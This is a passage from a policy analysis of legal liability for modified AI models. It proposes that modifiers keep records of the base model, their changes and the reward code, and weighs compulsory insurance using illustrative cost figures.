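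After an injury, records would help establish what happened. Williams and colleagues cite European food law, which requires each business to know who supplied a product and who bought it next, and suggest that modifiers could keep records of the original model and their changes. The records should also include the reward, though this is an inference. OpenAI's usual 30-day retention period for a former customer's content would be far too short, since the AI LEAD Act would give an injured person four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. SB 1047's seven-year period for computing records would be a better match.

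The shop's 32,000 training answers would take up only about 40 megabytes, so storage is not an obstacle. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because many customers do not want to hand over their scoring code. They could keep the code and give the platform a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short string that changes if anybody alters the code. A court could later use the fingerprint to check that the shop had handed over the original code. The fingerprint would not cover outside data or services that the code used, so the platform should also keep the answers with their scores or advantages.

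### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would address the problem of a shop too poor to pay damages, because the insurer would pay the injured shopper. It could also restore the shop's reason to be careful. In the example, after the platform's test, an insurer would expect to pay out $600 a year for a shop without a review and $300 for a shop with one. If the insurer passed the difference on as a discount, a shop that spent $150 on a review would save $300 on insurance, however little money it had. Platforms could require proof of insurance before releasing a model, much as landlords do with commercial tenants. This scheme is also an inference, and none of the three American texts contains it.

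The insurance would be difficult to price because insurers need a record of past claims, and verified injuries from modified models are very rare. If the true risk were a tenth of the invented figure, the fair discount would be $30, and no sensible shop would pay for a $150 review to get it. If the risk were ten times the invented figure, both the insurer and its customers could go bankrupt. Early policies would probably be expensive, full of exclusions, or both, and a law that made them compulsory too soon could drive out careful shops as well as careless ones. A legislature could start by requiring the records, so that insurers could use them to set prices.
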